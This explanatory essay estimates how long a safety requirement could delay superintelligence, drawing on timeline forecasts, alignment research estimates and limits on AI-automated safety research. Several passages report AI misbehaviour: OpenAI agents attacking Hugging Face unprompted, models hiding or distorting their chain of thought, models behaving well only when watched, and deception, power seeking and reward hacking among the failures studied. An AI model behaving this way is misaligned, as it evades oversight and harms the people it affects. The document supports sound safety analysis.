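# How long a safety requirement would delay superintelligence after it becomes technically possible

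## What does it mean for superintelligence to be possible but not yet built?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody has built it. Developers might learn how to build it years before anyone knows how to build it safely, and they or their governments might then decide to wait. During that wait, superintelligence would be possible but not yet built. Most writing about superintelligence is about when it will arrive, and explains the timing by chips, algorithms and money rather than by a decision to wait. How long the wait could last depends on how hard the safety research turns out to be, and on whether everyone able to build superintelligence agrees to wait.

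Most of that safety research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers align today's models partly by observing their behaviour and training them not to repeat what the developers dislike. This works less well when a model's output is too clever or too fast for people to judge. Superalignment is the alignment of systems much more capable than the people who must check them. Nobody has yet had such a system to practise on.

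Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argued for holding back in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. All the companies' evidence for their alignment methods comes from models that are still below human level in important respects, and Irving expects something to change when models pass that level. His example is Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist remarks while answering factual questions. After the team trained it on poetry, it still avoided such remarks on factual questions but readily wrote vile poems about racism. A company can tolerate that failure in a chatbot and try again, but a serious alignment failure in a superintelligence might leave nobody able to do so.

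Many researchers share some of this worry. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues, and it released the answers in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that the 1,580 respondents in the analysis gave an average chance of 18%, and a median of 10%, that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. These figures are rough, because only about one in ten of those invited replied and the sample probably contains too few people from the frontier companies. They are still high enough to explain the appeal of a safe-build requirement, which is a rule, law or norm that lets developers build superintelligence only once they meet a stated safety standard. A treaty, a licensing statute or a company's own policy could contain one.

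### The shorter of two delays

The feasibility date is when somebody could first build superintelligence if nobody held back for safety. The arrival date is when somebody builds it, safely or not. The gap is the time between these two dates.

From the feasibility date two clocks run. One measures the safe delay, the time a careful developer still needs to meet the safe-build requirement. The other measures the reckless delay, the time until some developer builds superintelligence without meeting it. That reckless developer could be a company or a state, and its motive could be optimism, rivalry or plain indifference. Whichever clock runs out first fixes the arrival date:

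*arrival date = feasibility date + the shorter of the safe delay and the reckless delay*

Suppose superintelligence becomes feasible in 2030, the safe delay is 15 years and the reckless delay is 4. The careful developer would be ready in 2045. The reckless one builds in 2034, so superintelligence arrives in 2034, unsafe, with eleven years of safety work still to do. Changing the two invented delays, and keeping 2030, gives the following:

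| Safe delay | Reckless delay | Arrival date | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 4 years | 2034 | No |
| 10 years | 4 years | 2034 | No |
| 3 years | 4 years | 2033 | Yes |
| 15 years | 10 years | 2040 | No |
| 15 years | 20 years | 2045 | Yes |

Shortening the safety research from 15 years to 10 achieves nothing by itself, because the reckless developer still builds superintelligence in 2034. Restraining reckless developers for ten years delays superintelligence by six more years, but it is still built unsafely. A gap of twenty years therefore requires both the safety research and the restraint to last at least twenty years. The gap will be short if restraint fails early, or if the research finishes early and people have no other reason to keep waiting.

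If researchers have already met the standard by the feasibility date, the safe delay and the gap are both zero. If no method ever meets it, the safe delay is infinite and the gap equals the reckless delay. Nobody knows how long the safe or reckless delay will be, so a serious forecast of the arrival date needs a probability distribution for each.

"Unsafe" in this scheme means only that the builder did not meet the standard, so the system might still turn out well. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humanity to stop would want to eliminate it, given the effort companies now put into safety. He also thinks that a very good alignment team with years to work and plenty of compute (chips and computing time) would lower the odds of disaster by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team in a hurry.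 If he is roughly right, the extra years would be very valuable, though waiting also means forgoing benefits and accepting other risks.

### Slowing down before or after the capability exists

Much of the delay could come before anyone has built superintelligence or knows how to build it. Irving distinguishes a last-minute pause from a longer coordinated slowdown. In a last-minute pause, a company close to training a very dangerous model would stop for at least a few months and move resources from capabilities to safety. It might also accept algorithms two to ten times slower if they were safer. In the longer slowdown, several countries would agree by treaty to slow or stop development.

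Alexander prefers slowing AI development to stopping it. He imagines the United States and China monitoring each other's data centres and limiting training to an agreed rate, slow enough for researchers to test each generation of models thoroughly before release. He is less hopeful about a complete stop, because better technology and algorithms would eventually let small groups outside both countries' control get ahead.

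A slowdown of this kind postpones the date at which anyone can build superintelligence, so counting from that date understates the delay. Suppose that at the start of 2027 three years of work remain at full speed, so that superintelligence would be feasible in 2030. Governments then halve the pace, the work takes six years, and superintelligence becomes feasible in 2033. Developers hold back for another two years and build it in 2035. Counting from 2033 gives a delay of two years, although restraint delayed superintelligence by five. If the agreement slowed progress enough, the safety work might be finished before superintelligence became feasible, and this way of counting would show no delay at all.

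The feasibility date is therefore the date when superintelligence would become possible in the full-speed world, where nobody holds back for safety. In the example, that date stays at 2030, and all five years count towards the gap.

Even at full speed, a shortage of chips or a research approach that stops yielding improvements makes the feasibility date itself later. Alexander thinks that a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028 might do this. The word "slowdown" causes confusion because it can mean either this kind of obstacle or a deliberate delay. BetaKit (2026) reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years. He meant that the current pace could not last forever but showed no sign of ending soon, and was not predicting that governments would decline to act.

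The timing of a delay also affects the two clocks. Researchers who slow down early can study only weaker models, and Irving distrusts evidence from those. Pausing later gives them a system much closer to superintelligence to study, but anyone who steals it would have that system too. I would not assume that a year of delay before the capability exists is worth the same as a year after.

### When would superintelligence be feasible?

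The feasibility date is a counterfactual, and most published forecasts do not separate it from deliberate delay. A forecaster who says "2040" may think that the technology needs until 2040, or that it needs until 2032 and governments will then hold it back. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people mean by a timeline, ranging from the development of a system with particular capabilities to everyone being dead, and notes that pacing or pausing frontier development would make timelines longer. Forecasters can no longer ignore that possibility as remote. By early December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had published a second essay on pacing the frontier, with proposals for legislation (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*).

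In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, admitted that it had not been clear about what it was predicting. Its supplementary materials implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but its forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had assumed the opposite. The group now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, so its predicted dates are very close to feasibility dates.

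In their latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its automated researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive by the end of 2028.

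Lifland and colleagues were most influenced by a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, an outcome that had less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive model. They then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they filtered their full model to match only the 1.7-fold figure, the median arrival date was February 2027.

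The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on the same information about one company. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the update but still puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that it handles far shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle in practice at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the fast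 forecasts imply.

Before the METR report, Irving estimated two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. He said it could also take 10 to 20 years and that he hoped it would. He attaches no explicit condition to his estimate in the published interview, but he spends much of the interview urging governments to slow down, so I read the estimate as what happens if they don't.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, is at the other end. Its median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, said 2047. AGI here means AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a lower bar than superintelligence. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the experts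 gave a median chance of 80%. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 falls to about 40%, and their median date moves to somewhere in the later 2050s.

So the 2050 and 2027 forecasts answer different questions. The institute's condition concerns whether AGI comes this century, and leaves its experts free to account for any regulation, treaties or pauses they expect. Some of the gap between the forecasts must come from this. I doubt most of it does, because the experts would have to expect decades of restraint. A simpler explanation is that they expect slower technical progress, and their recent record is a reason to doubt that expectation. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, though less than superforecasters and the general public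 had.

The forecast date also depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

Two other estimates come closer to the date when superintelligence becomes technically possible. In the first half of 2026, the forecasting team Sentinel asked its forecasters when an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task would exist, assuming no catastrophe and no slowdown by governments or developers. Their answers ranged from 2028 to 2050, with a median of 2039. Alexander gives even odds of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a median of four more years until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. Adding the medians is crude, but it gives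 about 2038. In a footnote, he excludes nuclear war and an international pause, but not national regulation. Unlike most forecasters, he estimates the chance of a pause separately, giving a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed one before it is too late.

A forecast of when superintelligence would arrive if nobody slows down can still be slightly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a known flaw in conditional forecasts, in which people ask what will happen *if* a party wins an election when they want to know what its winning would *cause*. The same flaw applies here because Alexander thinks pauses are more likely when AI takes longer to develop, which leaves more time for warnings. Futures without a pause are therefore disproportionately fast ones, and a forecast for them gives an earlier date than the average across all futures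 if each ran at full speed. I would guess that this bias is small compared with the disagreement between forecasters.

I think a feasibility date anywhere from 2028 to 2040 is reasonable, with substantial weight on the early end. Christiano's remark that in four years billions of AI systems could outperform the best humans at everything would put it at 2030. An earlier date can also lengthen the safe delay. If the safety research would be finished in 2045 regardless, the delay is 5 years with a feasibility date of 2040 and 17 years with one of 2028.

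## How long do researchers think the safety research would take?

Published answers range from no time at all to several decades, and one argument implies that no amount of time would be enough. The researchers rarely have the same standard of safety in mind. Some are satisfied if extinction looks unlikely, while others want high confidence in safety before anybody builds superintelligence. A short estimate and a long one can therefore both be correct if the long one assumes a stricter standard.

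### Present methods may nearly suffice

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former researcher at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

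One reason for optimism is that AI developed differently than people expected. In the 2010s, much of the most impressive AI learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it wasn't clear how anyone would teach human values to such a system. Today's language models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, which gives them a fair understanding of human values. A company can then train a model to be "harmless" because the model already partly understands what the word means.

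Garriga-Alonso also expects plenty of chances to correct mistakes. He thinks no single new model will give anyone a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models require a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one model to the next has been extremely smooth. Dalrymple found current models better aligned than he had expected, and he is hopeful about methods that use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones.

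A model that understands human values may not act on them, though. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki warns that a model whose thoughts look well-intentioned can, with enough training on very hard objectives, learn to distort those thoughts until they justify whatever achieves the objective.

Several people who welcome the progress still think the hard part lies ahead. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says researchers are doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing stronger models had worked better than he expected, but he also expects a lot to break down once models are far beyond human level.

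Dalrymple's 5–8% is low compared with his old figure but very high compared with the risk people accept from other technologies. If a safe-build requirement tolerated that much risk, his estimate would imply no delay. The computer scientist Stuart Russell instead uses the risk people accept from nuclear reactors as his benchmark, and he thinks companies must make their systems millions of times safer to meet it.

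Both optimists formed their views before the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without being told to. Pachocki reports that the agents followed one rule, against manipulating people, but broke others that OpenAI had tried to teach them in different settings. This is evidence against the idea that present training methods are enough. But nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and researchers could study what had gone wrong, which is roughly how Garriga-Alonso expects failures to go.

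### An extra year or two

That incident helped persuade Dario Amodei that development should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

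He believes that "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent the time on alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment risks, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and today's models are much better subjects. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for better-run operations, alignment itself, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and more testing.

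Amodei says "a year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't say how much risk would remain, so this is not an estimate of how long the safety research would take. He has elsewhere put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Halving that would be a great reduction, but it would still leave a chance of one in eight.

Amodei (2026) sounds more confident in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He wants developers to slow down rather than stop, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts his claim about the risks more than he argues for it. He reads Amodei as saying that good operations and moderate caution should be enough. That largely works for today's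 systems, but Amodei's essay gives little reason to expect it to keep working for much stronger ones.

The AI Futures Project also disagrees with him about the number of years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that reducing the risk to a very small level would take "many years of slowdown". The group does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. Lifland doesn't say how many years "many" is, so his position overlaps with some much longer estimates.

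### Four years and a fifth of the compute

OpenAI set the best-known public deadline. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it on vast amounts of compute to do the rest of the work. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had already secured, spread over the four years.

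OpenAI also defined success, which few others have done. A solution had to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. The company called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success, but it was optimistic because many ideas had shown promise in early experiments, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models.

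The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*) that it never received anything close to 20%. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the promised share. The 20% could have meant 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth.

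The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote after resigning that it had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, said publicly that safety work had to rise to match the stakes, and described an approach that put more emphasis on testing the models then in development and less on theory for future ones.

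Nobody tested the four-year estimate, because it assumed a concerted effort with a large and reliable budget, and the effort ended after ten months with a small one. The episode is weak evidence about how hard alignment is, and stronger evidence that a calendar estimate depends on resources the company may prefer to spend on products. A safe-build requirement might change that preference, because a company that could not build superintelligence until the safety work was finished would have a strong commercial reason to finish it.

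In September 2026, ten months before the old deadline, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He did not say how many years the research would take. His statement concerns the next few generations of models, which presumably have to meet a lower safety standard than superintelligence would.

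Pachocki thinks the central difficulty is generalisation, meaning how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. Developers can reward good behaviour during training, but the model may not behave well in situations that training left out. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of when it will, and he thinks one is unlikely to come soon, at least without help from more powerful AI.

Without a theory, developers have to rely on checking, and OpenAI's main method, reading a model's chain of thought, is getting weaker. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing the content of that reasoning so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at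 manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it down.

Pachocki thinks GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but he doubts that alignment will improve faster than general intelligence does.

### Decades, or no amount of time

Some researchers suspect that the work has to happen in sequence, with each idea depending on the one before it. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* raises two open questions, whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that adding people can't speed up, and whether Anthropic is prepared for a pause of ten years or more. If alignment does need that kind of research, a bigger budget would shorten the safe delay much less than OpenAI's plan assumed.

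The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI safety since the early 2000s, favours an international halt to frontier AI development until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without risking catastrophe. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the team writes that reaching that confidence could take "decades of dedicated research". It thinks developers are on track to build superintelligence with little or no understanding of how it works and no robust way to steer it.

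An argument about trial and error explains much of this pessimism. It appears in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website of a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (ASI is artificial superintelligence). In steps, it goes like this:

1. Scientists usually reach the right theory after first agreeing on a wrong one, and they change their minds when observations force them to.
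2. The decisive observation for a theory of aligning superintelligence is what happens when an AI actually becomes radically smarter.
3. If the theory is wrong, that observation consists of an unfriendly superintelligence that nobody can stop.
4. Nobody then survives to work out a better theory.
5. Researchers would therefore have to get the theory right before seeing the evidence that normally corrects them.

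The book's website illustrates the first step with astronomy. Scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun went round the Earth, and most rejected Copernicus when he proposed the reverse. Opinion shifted after Galileo turned a telescope on Jupiter and saw moons circling it. The astronomers had been wrong for centuries, but nothing terrible followed from their mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that retries matter more than time. They think humanity probably wouldn't have much trouble if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would very likely settle on the wrong answer if it had three hundred years of theory and no chance to watch an AI become radically smarter a few times. Both figures are illustrations and aren't derived from data.

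Taken literally, the argument implies that no delay would be long enough. It is also hard to reconcile with the estimate of decades from MIRI's own governance team. If 300 years of theory would probably fail, it isn't obvious why 30 would be enough. Perhaps the team means decades as a minimum, or expects people to find a safer way of gathering evidence during a long halt.

The argument also challenges OpenAI's test of success, which is whether it can convince the machine learning and safety community. Yudkowsky and Soares think a community without the decisive evidence will tend to agree on something false. If they are right, the community's agreement would not show that OpenAI had succeeded. A safe-build requirement that relied on expert consensus would have the same weakness.

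Garriga-Alonso replies that developers approach the decisive trial gradually, releasing a series of models that are each somewhat stronger than the last, so they can fail at alignment many times and still recover. Leike similarly says that safeguards can evolve along with the models. Researchers also deliberately train small models to misbehave, then test which methods detect or fix the problem. They call these models "model organisms", after the species that biologists study in the lab, such as fruit flies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, values them as a testing ground for repeated attempts.

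Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this and still object that at some point a model becomes strong enough for its failure to be permanent, and that every earlier success came from a model below that point. Early steam engines show how experience with one machine can leave people unprepared for the next. The first commercial steam pump dates from 1698 and the first steam-powered vehicle from around 1769. The vehicle's builder is said to have left out the brakes and driven it into a wall. Seventy years of work on stationary pumps had given nobody a reason to think about brakes.

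The disagreement is about how big the last step is, and whether methods that work just before it still work just after. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, the strongest model whose failure people can survive will closely resemble the weakest one whose failure they can't, and most of what researchers learn from the first should apply to the second. If AI systems take over AI research and produce a huge improvement within months, the two models will be much less alike. Smooth progress until 2025 supported Garriga-Alonso's view. Amodei's account of the acceleration since the summer of 2026 supports the other side, as does Pachocki's expectation that the coming years will bring capability jumps at least as large as the recent ones.

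The size of the steps is partly a choice. A slowdown that forced developers to test each small improvement before making the next would bring the world closer to the one Garriga-Alonso describes. This may be the best argument for pacing, even if a year or two is far too short to finish the research.

Researchers can already observe whether methods carry over from one model to the next. The evidence is mixed: Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, but its chain of thought is a less reliable guide. A more worrying possibility is that a capable model behaves well only because it believes people are watching. In that case, more trials below the danger point would add false confidence, which is why Pachocki insists that future systems must hold human values whether or not they think anyone is supervising them. On balance, the prediction about 300 years looks too gloomy because it gives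 almost no weight to what people could learn from systems just short of superintelligence. But developers who proceed in small steps must still take the last one, and nobody has shown how to test whether a method will carry over when they do.

### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard AI safety might be, with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Apollo was the American programme that put people on the Moon. P versus NP is an open question in computer science about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Hubinger has said that if alignment only requires training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, then the problem is at the steam engine mark or easier.

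The table below attaches quantities of work to the marks, which makes them more informative. The quantities are rough estimates, most of them from chatbots asked to research the history. For AI safety, they range from 3,600 to 27,000 person-years since 2001, with a middle value of about 10,000. The range is so wide partly because different chatbots gave very different answers to the same question.

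| Problem | Work in person-years | Time taken | When it had received as much work as AI safety has now | Time still needed from then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years | Between 1870 and about 1900 | 30 years to none |
| Rocketry, to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years | Between 1945 and 1954 | 15–24 years to the first Moon landing |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far | 55 years so far | About now | Unknown |

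The Apollo row is somewhat encouraging. In 1954 American rockets flew about 200 miles and crashed, and most informed observers would have said a Moon landing was decades or generations away. It happened 15 years later because the United States government spent about $200 billion in today's money, and NASA and its contractors had the equivalent of well over 200,000 people working full time, on average, from 1958 to 1972. The AI safety workforce is far smaller. An alignment problem the size of Apollo would take 15 to 24 years only if governments committed money and people on a similar scale.

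The total amount of work therefore doesn't determine how long the research would take. One informed guess is that alignment research is 10–20% finished. If that guess is right and the 10,000 person-years spent so far produced that progress, another 40,000 to 90,000 would remain. That would take 2,000 full-time researchers 20 to 45 years, or 10,000 researchers 4 to 9 years. These field sizes are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that people can do all the work in parallel. If some of it must be done in sequence, the larger field could take longer than 4 to 9 years.

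Mathematical conjectures are a poor guide for a different reason. P versus NP has been open for 55 years, and Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350, but people remember these problems because they took so long. Mathematicians settled thousands of other conjectures within a year, and people don't cite those as examples. An average over famous problems will therefore greatly overstate how long a typical one takes.

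Progress on a famous conjecture can stall because an idea is missing. People have done less work on P versus NP than they did on steam engine safety, yet few people believe that a government could settle it by hiring a hundred thousand mathematicians. Alignment would be this kind of problem only if most current work were useless for superintelligence and the solution depended on some abstract advance that few people are pursuing. Some researchers believe both. That would be unusual for a safety problem, because engineers normally make things safe by adding one precaution after another, as they did with aircraft and nuclear plants.

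Engineers learned to make boilers safe over a long period in which boilers kept exploding, aircraft designers learned from crashes, and Apollo continued after losing three astronauts. These successes show only how long safety takes when people can fail and try again. If MIRI is right that the last step can't be retried, the figures in the last column are better read as minimums.

Another way to express difficulty is as a ratio, sometimes called the alignment tax. It is the number of years humanity would need to build aligned AGI if nobody built it before being more than 95% confident that it was safe, divided by the number of years AGI will take in the world as it is. A ratio of 1 means that safety adds no time. By one reading of the camps' views, people who dismiss the problem imply a ratio of about 1, the frontier companies imply 1.1 to 1.5, and many researchers at places like MIRI put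 substantial weight on 2 or more, with some chance of a far higher figure. The camps did not publish these numbers themselves.

The same ratio can be applied to superintelligence, and it then converts easily into a safe delay:

*safe delay = (ratio − 1) × years until the feasibility date*

Counting from the start of 2027, if safety research takes 1.5 times as long as making superintelligence feasible, the delay is 1.5 years for a feasibility date of 2030 and 6.5 years for 2040. If it takes twice as long, the delays are 3 and 13 years. An earlier feasibility date therefore shortens the delay, whereas it would lengthen the delay if the safety research finished in a fixed year.

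Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether safety research speeds up when capabilities do. Pachocki gives some reason to think it does, because the alignment advances he values most came out of general AI progress. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, required models that reasoned in words. But if safety research still needs a slow sequence of theoretical ideas, faster chips and stronger models will speed it up less, and most of that work would remain if superintelligence became feasible around 2030.

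## Could AI systems do the safety research faster?

The estimates of decades assume that people will do most of the safety research, but AI companies expect to hand much of it to AI. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI released its first GPT model, and roughly six times as many did by 2025. Far more resources go into making AI more capable, and AI now helps with that too. Greenblatt says the companies fear that humanity will get "left in the dust" unless AI does much of the safety research.

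Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a typical version of the plan:

1. Developers build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and confirm that these agents aren't secretly pursuing goals of their own.
2. The agents help gather evidence that the next, more capable generation is safe, and each generation takes over more of the research.
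3. People hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

When Leike ran OpenAI's superalignment team, he hoped that automated researchers would do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". At Anthropic he describes a more modest first target, a model as good as his own team at alignment research that the team trusts more than itself. This model need not be superintelligent, so it should be easier to align than the systems it will study. The plan won't help if a useful automated researcher turns out to be as hard to align as a superintelligence.

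### What limits the speed-up

The time saved depends mostly on the work that AI can't speed up. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the relationship. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, then

*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

If AI could do 90% of a 30-year research programme 100 times faster, those 27 years would shrink to about three months. The other three years would remain, so the programme would take about 3.3 years. If AI could speed up only half the work, the programme would still take about 15 years. The table gives the programme's length for other combinations of speedup and share of work sped up.

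| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5 | 15.2 | 15 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 99% | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In the middle row, making AI infinitely fast instead of 100 times faster saves only three months. Raising the share of the research that AI speeds up from 90% to 99% saves 2.7 years.

Leike's hope of doing a thousand years of work in a week is far more demanding, because it requires a speed-up of about 52,000 times. AI would have to accelerate more than 99.998% of the work, and the parts of a 30-year programme that it couldn't accelerate would have to fit into about five hours. He may have meant the total amount of work, which many copies of an AI can produce in parallel. But if each idea depends on the one before, a thousand copies working for a year won't get as far as one copy working for a thousand years.

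Some experiments take a long time no matter how capable the researcher is. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out that the most serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Chips also limit how fast research can go. In his second Hinton Lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade. He thinks the same could happen in machine learning, but BetaKit reported that he also called machine learning "messier" and more dependent on compute.

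Human judgement takes time as well. If a paper takes 100 hours to write and one hour to check, and AI writes it instantly, people can finish about 100 times as many papers. If checking takes 20 hours, they can finish only six times as many. A research community, a regulator or a treaty body would also have to agree that the problem is solved, and would presumably want time to read the evidence, hear objections and ask for more tests.

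The same formula works when different steps speed up by different amounts. Suppose, using invented shares, that routine coding and short experiments make up 60% of the 30 years and go 100 times faster, long experiments make up 15% and go three times faster, judging the results makes up 20% and goes twice as fast, and reaching agreement makes up 5% and doesn't speed up. The programme then takes 6.2 years, of which the routine coding and short experiments take only about two months.

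AI will also speed up capabilities research, making superintelligence feasible sooner. Suppose that at the start of 2027, three years of capabilities work and 30 years of safety work remain at human speed, and AI cuts the safety work to 3.3 years. If AI doesn't speed up capabilities research, superintelligence becomes feasible in 2030 and the safe delay is about four months. If AI makes capabilities research three times faster, superintelligence becomes feasible in 2028 and the safe delay is 2.3 years. Chen and colleagues expect capabilities research to benefit more than safety research, because developers get quicker and clearer feedback on a model's capability than on its safety.

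### Anthropic's experiment with ten known failures

Researchers at Anthropic have tried out part of the plan. In an experiment earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. In August, Chen and colleagues tried a wider range of problems. They chose ten alignment failures that existing tests can measure:

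- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- jailbreaks, where a user disguises a harmful request and the model complies
- prompt injection, where the model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
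- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. It then shared the result and the code, which the other agents could build on. Before each training run, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected any method that used test data or imitated a stronger model.

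A method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Raising a model from 40% to 85% on a test, for example, would close 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results so that a method scored zero if any one of them did not improve. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

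The agents found improvements for all ten failures, closing 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

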